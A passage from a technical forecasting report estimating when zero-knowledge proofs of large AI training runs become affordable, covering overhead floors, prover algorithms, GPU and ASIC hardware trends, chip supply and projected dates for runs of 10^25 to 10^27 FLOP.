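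Handling the non-linear functions more cleverly won't help much either. Jo (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Lookup-Based zkML*, shows that in one modern family of lookup arguments, the work per lookup depends on which table entries the prover reads, not on the values in them, so a simple function takes as much work as a complicated one. Developers can still reduce the work by using narrower tables or designing models that need fewer lookups.

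### What moves the floor

Wider models have a lower floor. Doubling the width of every layer quadruples the arithmetic per token but only doubles the number of values outside attention, which halves those values' contribution to the floor. Adding layers doesn't lower the floor, because the arithmetic and the number of values then grow at the same rate.

Large batches also lower the overhead, because they spread the values from each weight update over more tokens. With a batch of 15 million tokens, these values add only about 0.1% to the number of values per token. A batch of 2,048 tokens would add 790 million values per token and raise the floor without attention scores from 0.4 to about 4.

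Long texts raise the floor because the number of attention scores per token grows with their length. At 131,072 tokens the floor is about 6.5, even after counting the extra arithmetic that attention needs at this length. Developers usually train on such long texts for only a small part of a run. In some newer models, most layers attend only to nearby tokens, which Solberg points out would remove most of the scores.

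Mixture-of-experts models may have a higher overhead than dense ones, but the evidence is mixed. Sable takes about seven to nine times as long per active parameter for Qwen3-30B-A3B as for the dense Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters for each token, but the attention work and the commitment to all the weights don't shrink when fewer experts are active. FlashProve shows no such slowdown on a much larger mixture-of-experts model, though with texts of only 1,024 tokens.

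### What the floor means for β

With β = 0.1, the proof can take at most 0.6 milliseconds per token. In that time an H100 can move just under 10 bytes for each of the 211 million values, barely enough to write a 4-byte value and read it back once. Better software can't bring the present kind of proof within that limit. Meeting it would require committing to far fewer or far smaller values, or prover hardware with much cheaper memory bandwidth. A sampled proof avoids the problem because it skips most of the values.

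A limit of β = 1 is about equal to the floor at 8,192 tokens. It would also force the developer to prove each step during training, while the values are still in memory. A prover that starts after the run has to repeat the training to recover those values, which adds about 1 to the overhead even if the rest of the proof takes no compute.

Let ωf be the floor. If only the part of the overhead above it shrinks by a factor of a per year, the waiting time becomes

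t = log((ω0 − ωf)/(β − ωf)) / log(a)

With ω0 = 2,000, a = 3 and a limit of β = 1, a floor of ωf = 0.4 lengthens the wait from 6.9 to 7.4 years. The floor matters less when the limit is more generous, but if β is at or below ωf, the overhead never falls to the limit.

This floor is unproven, and a new protocol could get below it by not committing to attention scores or by packing several small values into one field element. A forecaster who expects such a protocol should lower ωf, and one who thinks 100 bytes per value is too optimistic should raise it.

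### Whether AI research will speed this up

AI systems have begun to produce new algorithms. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the points of a network with the smallest total weight. This solved a problem that had been open for decades. They credited the main ideas entirely to an OpenAI model, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Finding a faster prover is a similar task, with the advantage that anyone can time the result.

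The spanning-tree result also shows why such a discovery may not save much money. A randomized linear-time algorithm had existed since the 1990s, so the new one settled a theoretical question but changed little in practice. Provers are in a similar position because sumcheck already takes time proportional to the amount of data. The remaining task is to reduce the work per value, mostly through better codes, hashes and GPU programs.

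AI may help more by checking security arguments. A faster protocol is useless if it accepts false proofs, and human review is slow. Dalal had Anthropic's Claude formalize the main theorems behind VEIL in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. He regards the result as strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but not a substitute for thorough peer review. FlashProve and *FlashProve-Next* also come with Lean proofs. Song, an independent researcher, published 28 Lean files with several provers and a verifier the same month FlashProve appeared. His system gains speed by checking random samples, so it isn't evidence that full proofs need less computation.

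If AI tripled the yearly factor from 3 to 9, the overhead would fall from 2,000 to 2 in about three years instead of six. After that it would reach the floor, and faster research would help only if it led to a way to handle fewer values. AI can bring the date for β = 1 forward by several years, but bringing the date for β = 0.1 forward would require a different method of proof.

### Values for a

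| | a per year | Years from an overhead of 2,000 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5 | 10.4 |
| Central | 3 | 3.8 |
| High | 6 | 2.3 |

The low value assumes that the switch to small fields and hashing was a one-time gain and that progress continues at the pace of *zkLLMPoT* and the GPT-2 provers. The central value is at the upper end of the chip-corrected slope for large models. Selective reporting is a reason to choose a lower value, but training provers haven't yet switched to small fields and hashing, as inference provers have, and AI will probably speed up the work. The high value assumes that well-funded teams make that switch soon and that AI then keeps finding improvements. A factor of 6 is plausible for two or three years but would be hard to sustain for ten.

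Sable's techniques should allow an overhead of about 30 for a large training run. Ten years seems too long for developers to take to apply existing techniques, so the low value of a is more believable after they have caught up. A forecaster who thinks the transfer to training will be easy can instead start from a lower ω0, such as 200, but combining that with the high value of a would count the same improvement twice.

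## What faster hardware adds, and when it cancels out

Better chips make proofs cheaper, but they also make training cheaper. A forecaster therefore needs two numbers for hardware. One is h, the factor by which proving per dollar improves each year. The other, r, is h divided by the yearly improvement in training per dollar. A buyer with a fixed sum of money benefits from all of h, but the overhead factor ω responds only to r:

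g = a × r

When r = 1, the hardware gain cancels out and g equals a. When r is below 1, each new generation of chips raises ω, and Nvidia's data-center GPUs have probably been raising it since 2020.

### Why a newer chip can raise the overhead

Training runs on a GPU's matrix units (tensor cores), while provers run mostly on its ordinary 32-bit integer units. *ZKProphet* (Verma, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) timed the multiplication of field elements on eight Nvidia GPUs, from the V100 of 2017 to the H100. It took about 2,660 clock cycles on every GPU, so most of the difference in speed came from the number of streaming multiprocessors, the identical blocks that make up a GPU. The L40S was 1.5 times as fast as the H100 they tested and has 25% more of these blocks.

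| | A100 | H100 | B200 | Gain, A100 to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit matrix operations per second | 312 trillion | 989 trillion | 2,250 trillion | 7.2 |
| 32-bit integer multiply-adds per second | 9.7 trillion | 17 trillion | 19 trillion | 1.9 |
| Memory bandwidth per second | 2.04 TB | 3.35 TB | 8 TB | 3.9 |
| Price | $12,000 | $25,000 | $40,000–50,000 | about 3.8 |

The first two prices are from Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*. The third, from MEXC's *The AI Chip War Heats Up* (2026), is a rougher press figure for Blackwell chips in general. The integer row is 64 operations per cycle times the number of multiprocessors times the peak clock speed. Xia and colleagues measured almost exactly this rate for the A100.

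Suppose a proof takes 1,000 times as long as training when both run on A100s, and only the speed of integer arithmetic limits the prover. On H100s, training is 3.2 times faster and the proof 1.7 times faster, so the ratio ω rises to about 1,800. On B200s, the proof takes half as long as on A100s, but training speeds up far more, so ω reaches 3,800, or 7,500 if the developer also switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training.

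The developer could instead train on B200s and keep the A100s for proving. A B200 does 7.2 times as much training as an A100 for 3.8 times the price, so ω would be about 1,900. The estimate of ω0 includes a correction of 1.6 for H100 prices for the same reason.

If memory bandwidth limits the prover, ω also rises to about 1,800 on B200s, but all of that increase came with the H100. Bandwidth and 16-bit training speed grew about equally from the H100 to the B200, so the floor on the overhead barely changed.

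Wider field elements make integer arithmetic a more likely limit than memory speed. *zkDuel* (Narang, Daftardar and Reagen, 2026) explains that a 256-bit multiplication takes 64 multiply-adds on 32-bit pieces, plus carrying and reduction. A 31-bit multiplication takes only one multiply-add, plus reduction, but the number still occupies an eighth as much memory, so the newer small-field provers benefit more from fast memory.

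Even routines that are limited by memory bandwidth on the A100 and H100 may not be able to use all of a B200's bandwidth. The A100 and H100 can perform about five integer operations for every byte they move, but the B200 can perform only 2.3. A routine that needs four operations per byte would leave about 40% of the B200's bandwidth idle.

Workstation and gaming chips may suit provers better. Users in *Blackwell Integer*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, say the company's specifications now list 128 integer additions per cycle for each multiprocessor in the Blackwell versions of these chips. That is twice the rate in the table above, though Nvidia has revised the figure several times. Solberg's Sable ran on one of these workstation chips.

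### Proving on matrix units

Provers could keep pace with training if they ran on the same matrix units. *TensorZKP* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds field arithmetic out of low-precision matrix products and rewrites sumcheck and the encoding step in the same form. Its prover handles a circuit of 2^25 multiplication gates in 0.215 seconds, a reported 955 times as fast as a CPU and 36.2 times as fast as the best prover on ordinary GPU cores.

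Whether the second figure represents a large one-time gain depends on what is being compared. TensorZKP proves about 160 million gates per second, while Sable commits to about 1.5 billion values per second. Even if each gate counts as three values, Sable is about three times as fast. The comparison is rough because the two systems prove different things on different hardware, but it is a good reason not to divide today's best overhead by 36.

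Google's TPUs have even more of their arithmetic in matrix units. In *Enabling AI ASICs for Zero Knowledge Proof*, Tong, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the best existing proving algorithms on TPUs. The algorithms ran 30 times slower than expected because a TPU handles data only in large blocks. A redesigned version on eight TPU v6e chips had up to ten times the throughput of one V100 GPU on the number-theoretic transform (a Fourier transform over a finite field, which some provers need) and about the same throughput on elliptic-curve sums. The tenfold gain is for 753-bit numbers, which language model provers don't use, and the V100 is nine years old.

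Field arithmetic needs exact integer products, and Nvidia has made these much slower on the B300, its newest widely sold chip. The earlier B200 performs 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second in either integer or floating-point format. The B300 keeps the floating-point rate but performs only 150 trillion integer operations per second, about 30 times fewer (Chen 2026, *Spec Sheets Are Not Kernels*). By January 2026 the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

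This also makes it less attractive to train in integers, which would let a prover cover the GPU's arithmetic exactly. On a B300, 8-bit integer training would be slower than 16-bit training on an A100.

Floating-point units give exact answers when the numbers are small enough to need no rounding. A program can therefore avoid rounding a large product by computing its remainders after division by several small numbers, then reconstructing the product from those remainders. For example, 11 is the only positive whole number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 5.

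*FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler, 2026) uses this method for 64-bit scientific arithmetic. The computation takes 30 matrix products in FP8, compared with about 16 in 8-bit integers. If a prover could do the same, losing the integer units would slow its matrix arithmetic by a factor of about two instead of 30. Nobody seems to have built such a prover yet.

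### Where the proving time goes

A chip that speeds up one part of a prover leaves the rest as slow as before. Xia and colleagues measured how much of the running time each part takes in three language-model provers on A100s.

| Prover and input | Opening commitments | Lookups | Computing the witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 7B parameters, 1,024 tokens | 35.9% | not stated | 32% |
| zkLLM, 7B parameters, 2,048 tokens | 25.5% | not stated | 44.0% |
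| VeriLoRA, 7B parameters, 64 tokens | 46.7% | 27–39% | 3.6% |
| VeriLoRA, 7B parameters, 2,048 tokens | 26.1% | 27–39% | 16.0% |
| DeepProve, 270M parameters, 64–1,024 tokens | 5–9% | 45–63% with sumcheck | 3–6% |

DeepProve spends another 18–25% of its time making commitments. Its timers can't separate lookups from the sumchecks inside them. Expander, a different prover, spent 80–85% of its time on sumchecks when proving a single transformer block.

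Xia and colleagues also ran the main routines separately on an A100 to find what limits each one:

| Routine | Main limit | Share of memory bandwidth used |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic-curve sums | Waiting for earlier large-number operations | 15–23% |
| Simple sumcheck | Integer arithmetic | 31–59% |
| Lookup | Threads waiting for each other, and integer arithmetic | up to 5% |
| Number-theoretic transform | Scattered memory access | 26–39% |
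| Encoding | Memory bandwidth | 74–76% |
| Hashing with BLAKE3 | Instructions that load data | 12% |

Only encoding comes close to using all the bandwidth, so faster memory alone would do little for most of these routines. The result for the number-theoretic transform contradicts Verma and colleagues, who blamed the integer units. Xia and colleagues reached 74–76% of the bandwidth on the same card with a different data layout, which suggests that the code was limiting the speed.

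Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup when a routine that takes a share p of the time becomes s times faster:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a routine takes 40% of a prover's time and becomes 100 times faster, the whole prover becomes 1/(0.6 + 0.004), or about 1.7, times faster. Making the routine infinitely fast would hardly improve on that. In zkLLM at 2,048 tokens, opening commitments 100 times faster makes the whole prover only 1.3 times faster, and speeding up the witness work by the same factor as well makes it 3.2 times faster. To become ten times faster overall, a prover needs a hundredfold speedup on the work that takes up 91% of its time.

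Real systems behave the same way. *Chimera* (Farheen and Tsoutsos, 2026) moved sumcheck to a GPU. This made sumcheck 8 times faster but the whole prover only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster, according to the survey by Xia and colleagues. By Amdahl's law, sumcheck must have taken between 24% and 45% of the original time. In older proof systems, elliptic-curve sums took about 70% of the time. After programmers made those sums up to 800 times faster than on a CPU, Verma and colleagues found that the number-theoretic transform took up to 91% of the time.

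### Dedicated chips

Some researchers design hardware for proofs, either on FPGAs, whose circuits a user can rewire, or as ASICs, chips built for one purpose. Among the FPGA designs that Xia and colleagues review, the best makes one kind of commitment up to 264 times faster than a CPU, but a complete proof that uses it is only 3.85 times faster.

The ASIC design with the record speedup, PipeSC, runs sumcheck up to 2,756 times faster than a CPU but only 5 times faster than a GPU prover. zkPHIRE, a design for a complete proof system, is 1,486 times faster than a CPU. *Need for zkSpeed* (2025) reports an average speedup of 801 times over a CPU for another complete prover, based on a performance model.

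Comparisons with GPUs are more useful for a forecast, because a developer without ASICs would generate the proof on GPUs. The TensorZKP figures imply that an ordinary GPU prover is 26 times as fast as a CPU. The reported ASIC speedups are smaller when measured against GPUs, ranging from 5 to 86 times. The highest figure is from *SZKP* (2024), which simulated chips for an older, elliptic-curve proof system.

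Only three of the 20 accelerators in the survey were tested on neural networks, all of them convolutional networks for images. None was designed around lookups, and only one, a GPU system, speeds up computing the witness. A chip that left the witness to a GPU could make zkLLM at most 2.3 times faster on 2,048 tokens, even if everything else took no time.

A dedicated chip is also a risky investment. Xia and colleagues warn that proof systems change so quickly that a chip designed for one generation could be obsolete before it ships. The chip would still need expensive memory. The zkSpeed design has 2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, about as much as an A100.

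### Memory capacity

A prover also needs enough memory to run. The 13-billion-parameter LoRA step is too big for a 40-gigabyte A100 but runs on an 80-gigabyte one. Xia and colleagues measured its peak use there at 56 gigabytes, more than the 45 reported for VeriLoRA. Ordinary server memory can run out too. DeepProve needed 260 gigabytes to prove a model with only 270 million parameters on 1,024 tokens.

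A prover that needs more memory than the GPU has can swap data with the server's main memory, but this is slow. In *Performance Bottlenecks in Computing ZK Proofs on a GPU*, Carolino, Nussbaum and colleagues (2026) ran a general-purpose prover on GPUs with 16 and 24 gigabytes of memory. Proving time rose steeply once the memory was full, and a well-configured CPU could then be faster than the GPU.

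For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, the count used to derive the overhead floor gives about 1.7 million values per token in each layer, including gradients and attention scores. With 8,192 tokens and 4 bytes per value, one layer takes 55 gigabytes. Encoding typically at least doubles that, and 110 gigabytes is too much for an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory but fits on a B200 with 180. Memory therefore shouldn't prevent a proof at frontier scale, but it limits how much money a developer can save by proving on old chips, unless the prover splits each layer into smaller pieces.

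### The world's stock of chips

Even a buyer with unlimited money might not find enough chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 69 million H100-hours, so at ω = 1,000 proving it would take 69 billion, or about 8 million H100s running for a year. At the central ω0 of 2,000, the proof would need 16 million H100s for a year, and the proof of a 10^27 FLOP run would need 160 million.

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total computing power of all AI chips sold at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, Nvidia sold 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of that quarter's sales, so all chipmakers together sold about 4.5 million. The computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times per year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, chipmakers will add about 33 million in 2026, bringing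 the total to roughly 50 million by the end of the year. That is about three times the January figure, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the total also tripled during 2025.

Eight million H100s would be a sixth of that stock, but that fraction understates how much of the usable hardware a proof would need. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines H100-equivalents by 8-bit matrix operations, so a B200 counts as 2.3 H100s although it has only 1.1 times the integer throughput. About a third of the stock consists of TPUs and other chips for which nobody has published a language model prover. For a prover limited by integer arithmetic, the usable stock is probably equivalent to fewer than 20 million H100s, and one proof would take over 40% of it for a year. Renting that many would drive up the price, so the proof would cost more than the $190 billion calculated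 at $2.74 per H100-hour.

This limit matters mainly for buyers willing to pay many times the cost of the run, such as a government that badly wants one proof. At ω = 100, the proof would still need 800,000 H100s for a year. When ω reaches 1, the proof needs no more chips than the training did, so a chip shortage wouldn't delay a proof with β = 1 or less.

### Values for h and r

Between the A100 and the B200, 16-bit training throughput per dollar of chip price grew about 1.9 times in four and a half years, or 1.16 times per year. Epoch AI's broader estimate for AI chips is 1.49 times per year since 2023. The values below use 1.33 times per year, roughly midway between these two rates.

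| | h per year | r per year | g with a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.0 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Central | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| High | 1.6 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

The low value of h, 1.0, is based on the trend in data-center GPUs continuing. From the A100 to the B200, memory bandwidth per dollar stayed about the same and integer arithmetic per dollar fell by half. The value is not below 1.0 because a developer who can keep using older chips avoids that fall.

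The central value assumes that provers make some use of matrix units and cheaper workstation chips. It is also close to the recent value of r, which was about 0.87 per year for a prover limited by memory bandwidth. A higher value would be reasonable for the 2030s, because part of training's advantage comes from using numbers with fewer and fewer bits. Moving from 16 to 8 bits doubled training speed, and moving to 4 bits could double it again, but there is little room for further reductions after that.

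The high value of r also assumes dedicated hardware that proves ten times as much per dollar as GPUs, phased in over eight years. Tenfold is well within the range that chip designers report, though none has shown it for a language model. It would also be a one-time gain, so r would fall back once everyone had switched.

A forecaster who takes g directly from published overhead factors should leave r out, because those factors already include hardware gains. For example, the threefold yearly fall in overhead from zkLLM to FlashProve includes the move from the A100 to the H100.

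## Working out the dates for runs of 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP

With central values for every input, by early 2035 a full proof in fixed-point arithmetic should cost no more than the training it covers, but its cost never falls to a tenth of the training cost. A buyer with a fixed budget could first afford a proof between 2031 and 2046, depending on the budget and the size of the run. We calculated all the dates in this section ourselves, counting from December 2026. Unless otherwise stated, they apply to runs trained in arithmetic that a prover can follow exactly, which no known frontier run has used.

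### The inputs

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω0, today's overhead, fixed point | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| ω0, today's overhead, exact floating point | 10^7 | 10^10 | 3×10^10 |
| a, yearly gain from algorithms and software | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| h, yearly gain in proving per dollar from hardware | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| r, h divided by the yearly gain in training per dollar | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

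The low overhead of 200 relies on Attestable's result, which nobody outside the company can check yet. noze points out that Attestable has not named its proof system or published what a third party would need to rerun the benchmark.

With the central values, the overhead factor falls by a factor of a × r = 2.7 per year, and the cost of proving a fixed run falls by a factor of a × h = 3.6 per year. The ratio h/r implies that training gets cheaper by a factor of 1.33 per year. That is close to the long-run gain of about 30% a year in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and to the 1.3 in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

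The calculations also need a floor for the overhead, which we set at 0.4. This assumes that provers find a way to avoid committing to attention scores, or that most layers attend only to nearby tokens. If neither holds, the floor is about 1.0 for texts of 8,192 tokens.

### A limit set as a share of the training budget

An overhead factor of 1,000 takes ten years to fall to 1 if it halves every year. At a factor of 3 per year it takes 6.3 years, and at a factor of 10 it takes three. The central inputs start higher, at 2,000, and give

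t = log(2,000/1) / log(2.7) = 7.7 years

or mid-2034. Allowing for the floor makes the wait slightly longer:

t = log((2,000 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4)) / log(2.7) = 8.2 years

The limit β = 1 therefore becomes achievable in early 2035, whether the run is 10^25, 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP. With the low value of ω0 and the high value of r, the date would be mid-2031.

On the central path, the overhead is about 100 in December 2029, 38 a year later and 14 a year after that. The first few years are the most believable. Techniques that already work for inference should bring the overhead of training down to about 30, which the path reaches in early 2031. The path then takes another four years to get from 30 to 1, which requires algorithms that nobody has invented.

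The 2035 date also depends on the overhead having a low floor. If provers still have to commit to attention scores, the floor is 1.0, and the overhead approaches 1 without reaching it. The date for a developer willing to spend twice as much on the proof as on training is less sensitive to the floor, because the overhead still falls to 2 by mid-2034. With either budget, the developer has to produce the proof during training to avoid repeating the run.

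The simple formula's date for β = 0.1, ten years away in late 2036, must be discarded because 0.1 is below even the low floor. This is a problem for regulation, because Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that developers of frontier models could rationally accept an overhead of only a few percent, and they explicitly rule out a factor of two. If they are right, the β = 1 date has little practical value for commercial training, and a full proof would happen only if a government required it or paid for it.

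Sampled proofs can meet the stricter limit in theory. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B with a budget of $100 million, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose about 10,600 random checks. Most cover a single operation, and ten cover a whole training step. They estimate that the checks would cost $326,000 in total, or 0.33% of the budget. The record that makes the checks possible costs more, at 0.5–1.5% for computing fingerprints during training plus 1.6–8.2% for making the run reproducible.

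The estimate for the fingerprints may be too low. Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning system that commits to the values passed between blocks of the model and later reruns a sample of those blocks in trusted hardware. It adds 11–36% overhead to training, which would exceed a 10% limit even before any proofs were generated.

### A fixed sum for one particular run

Suppose a government wants a proof of one run from December 2026 and sets aside $10 million or $100 million. At an overhead of 1,000 and $2 per GPU-hour, proving runs of 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP today would cost about $14 billion, $140 billion and $1.4 trillion. With the central overhead of 2,000 and the October price of $2.74, the costs would be $38 billion, $380 billion and $3.8 trillion.

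For the smallest run and $100 million, the formula gives

t = log($38 billion / $100 million) / log(3.6) = 4.6 years

or mid-2031. Each tenfold increase in the size of the run adds 1.8 years, as does each tenfold cut in the budget. By this formula, the proof of a 10^26 FLOP run would cost $10 million in early 2035, and the proof of a 10^27 FLOP run would cost the same at the end of 2036.

Those last two dates are impossible. The proof comes after the run, so the developer has to repeat the training first. In early 2035, repeating the 10^26 FLOP run would still cost about $18 million, nearly twice the budget for the whole proof.

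The corrected cost adds 1 to the floor of 0.4 to pay for the repeated run. If C is the cost of the run today, the proof after t years costs

C / 1.33^t × (1.4 + 2,000/2.7^t)

We find the date by trying values of t. For the cost of proving a 10^26 FLOP run to fall to $10 million, t is 11.5 years, which gives spring 2038. Repeating the run would then cost $7 million, and the proof would add almost $3 million. The cost of proving a 10^27 FLOP run falls to $100 million at the same time, but doesn't reach $10 million until 2046. By then nearly all of the improvement comes from cheaper chips, so the 2046 date assumes twenty years of steady hardware progress and is very speculative.

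The correction barely affects the smaller and better-funded cases. The cost for the 10^25 FLOP run still falls to $100 million in mid-2031 and to $10 million in autumn 2033. The 2031 date is the best supported date here because it requires an overhead of only about 20, and Solberg's cost model suggests that near-perfect engineering of existing techniques would allow 19.

A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B falls between the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP cases. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, published estimates suggest it cost $60–120 million to train. A proof would cost $100 million in autumn 2032, more than two years before the β = 1 date. The dates differ because $100 million is within the estimates of what Meta paid at the time, while β = 1 limits the cost of the proof to what the same run would cost in the year of the proof, which by 2032 is only about $14 million.

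These dates also depend on rental prices, which don't always fall with the cost of chips. Epoch AI reports that GPU-hours became about 30% more expensive in the first months of 2026. A rise of that size delays the date by two to three months if the spending limit is a fixed sum, but has no effect if the limit is a share of the training budget, because training becomes more expensive too.

### Whether there are enough chips

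Chip supply does not limit any of these dates. At today's price, $100 million rents about 4,200 H100s for a year and $1 billion rents about 42,000. The world stock is roughly 50 million H100-equivalents.

For someone who wants a proof now, the supply of chips is a tighter limit than money. Proving the 10^26 FLOP run would take 16 million H100s for a year. There are fewer than 20 million that suit today's provers, and some of those aren't running yet. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents of all kinds had been sold by the end of 2025, but only 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months. A similar delay today would leave about 15 million usable chips, slightly fewer than the proof needs. The $380 billion price is therefore notional, because nobody could buy that much computing.

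The usable stock is also growing more slowly than the total because it excludes TPUs. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in a single quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the usable stock doubles each year and provers improve threefold, a proof of the 10^26 FLOP run started in spring 2028 would occupy a tenth of the usable chips for a year. A proof of the 10^27 FLOP run would take the same share for a year if started in mid-2029. The two proofs would cost about $70 billion and $140 billion, so only a few governments and the largest companies could afford them.

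### A fixed sum for whichever run is largest

An agency that has to verify each new frontier model needs the cost of proving each operation to fall faster than training runs grow. The largest known run, at 5×10^26 FLOP, would cost $1.9 trillion to prove today. If frontier compute keeps growing fivefold per year while the cost per operation falls by a factor of 3.6, the total cost of proving a frontier run rises by 39% every year, and an agency with $1 billion a year can never afford it. If training runs stop getting longer, compute growth slows to about 3.6 times per year, and the total stays at $1.9 trillion.

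The formula can give a date if spending grows more slowly, but the date is not believable. If the cost of frontier runs grows by a factor of 2.0 per year, the lower end of Cottier and colleagues' 95% confidence interval, the formula gives 2052, when a single run would cost $37 quadrillion.

The agency gets a realistic date if spending on the largest run stops growing. Compute then increases only as fast as chips improve, by a factor of 1.33 per year, and the agency's $1 billion budget becomes sufficient at about the start of 2035. This is almost the same date as for β = 1 because the largest run costs about $950 million, which is close to the agency's budget.

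Spending on training would have to level off very soon, though. If a proof always costs at least 0.4 times as much as the training run, $1 billion can never pay for the proof of a run that costs more than $2.5 billion. If training costs keep growing at Cottier and colleagues' central rate of 2.4 times per year, the largest run will pass $2.5 billion in early 2028, when its proof would still cost hundreds of times as much as the training.

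Growth in the leading developers' compute will probably slow eventually. Epoch AI expects total spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Once those developers use most of the world's AI compute, they could keep quadrupling their own only if total spending more than doubled every year. But a slowdown that begins in 2029 or 2030 would come too late to help an agency with $1 billion.

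### Exact proofs of floating-point training

If the proof has to cover the GPUs' own floating-point arithmetic, the overhead starts near 10^10. If it falls by a factor of 2.7 per year, it would reach 1 after 23 years, in 2050. The optimistic starting value of 10^7 gives 2043.

The floor rules out both dates. Without a shortcut for matrix products, the prover has to account for every rounded running sum, one for each multiply-accumulate. An H100 performs about 2×10^14 of these per second in training and can move 3.35×10^12 bytes per second. Writing one 4-byte value for each would therefore take

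2×10^14 × 4 / 3.35×10^12 ≈ 240

times as long as the training itself. At 100 bytes of memory traffic per value, the amount behind the fixed-point floor, the factor is about 6,000. No amount of faster code would bring this kind of proof near β = 1.

A shortcut such as sumcheck with a tolerance would change the calculation, but no trend exists for predicting its discovery. Nobody has proved backpropagation in native floating point for a large language model, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set a transformer with just one million parameters as the first target. They call this the riskiest step in their plan, because a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. A forecaster should therefore give no date for exact floating-point proofs. Training in integers is more likely to lead to a full proof, but that depends on whether developers accept the loss in accuracy.

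### A model of fixed capability

A regulator may care less about a particular run than about models with a particular capability. The compute needed to train such a model falls as developers find better training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale and uses it to estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of about six per year. Earlier work, cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the factor at three.

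Take a model as capable as one that needs 10^26 FLOP in December 2026. Three factors now lower the cost of proving its training each year: better provers (3), cheaper prover hardware (1.2) and less training to prove (6). Together they divide the cost by 21.6 per year:

t = log($380 billion / $100 million) / log(21.6) = 2.7 years

The proof would cost $100 million in mid-2029 and $10 million in spring 2030. With the older threefold estimate, both dates are about a year later. By spring 2030 the training run would need only 2×10^23 FLOP, about enough to train a 13-billion-parameter model on 2.7 trillion tokens. Provers have already handled forward passes and fine-tuning steps for models of that size, so this forecast requires less extrapolation from existing results than the others.

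However, the proof would cover a new, smaller run and give no evidence about the original. The new run would also fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by spring 2028, so a law based on training compute would no longer require the proof by default. Part of the efficiency gain may also come from training on text written by larger models, and a full proof wouldn't cover the compute used to write that text.

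Better training methods shrink the budget and the proof by the same factor, so the developer still has to wait until 2035 for β = 1, when a proof costs no more than the run.

A regulator interested only in capability doesn't need to wait for full proofs to become practical, because an outcome proof like the one in *zkLLMPoT* can show that the finished model scores within a range the auditor has set.

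### The dates together

The table uses the central inputs. The formula column leaves out the floor, and we have struck out the dates that the floor makes impossible. Every date passes the check against the stock of chips.

| Kind of limit | Run | Limit | Formula alone | With the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the training budget | any size | β = 1 | 2034 | early 2035 |
| Share of the training budget | any size | β = 0.1 | ~~2036~~ | never |
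| Share of the budget, exact floating point | any size | β = 1 | ~~2050~~ | never |
| Fixed sum, one particular run | 10^25 FLOP | $100 million | 2031 | 2031 |
| Fixed sum, one particular run | 10^25 FLOP | $10 million | 2033 | 2033 |
| Fixed sum, one particular run | 10^26 FLOP | $100 million | 2033 | 2033 |
| Fixed sum, one particular run | 10^26 FLOP | $10 million | ~~2035~~ | 2038 |
| Fixed sum, one particular run | 10^27 FLOP | $100 million | ~~2035~~ | 2038 |
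| Fixed sum, one particular run | 10^27 FLOP | $10 million | ~~2036~~ | 2046 |
| Fixed sum, largest run | compute growing fivefold per year | $1 billion | never | never |
| Fixed sum, largest run | spending flat from now on | $1 billion | 2034 | early 2035 |
| Fixed sum, fixed capability | as capable as 10^25 FLOP today | $100 million | 2028 | 2028 |
| Fixed sum, fixed capability | as capable as 10^26 FLOP today | $100 million | 2029 | 2029 |
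| Fixed sum, fixed capability | as capable as 10^27 FLOP today | $100 million | 2030 | 2030 |

The dates differ so much because progress affects each limit differently. When the limit is a share of the budget, cheaper chips and better training methods don't help, because they lower the budget along with the cost of the proof. Only lower overhead helps, and waiting longer makes no difference once the overhead reaches the floor.

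Chips get cheaper as provers improve, so a fixed budget will eventually be enough to prove a run of a given size. While provers are still improving quickly, a tenfold smaller budget delays that date by about two years. Once provers are near the floor, only chips keep getting cheaper, and the same cut delays it by eight years. This is why the date for a $10 million budget is 2033 for a run of 10^25 FLOP but 2046 for one of 10^27. The run needed to reach a fixed capability shrinks so fast that a tenfold smaller budget adds only nine months. The largest run of the day, by contrast, keeps growing, which can cancel all the progress in proving.

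## How far each assumption moves the date

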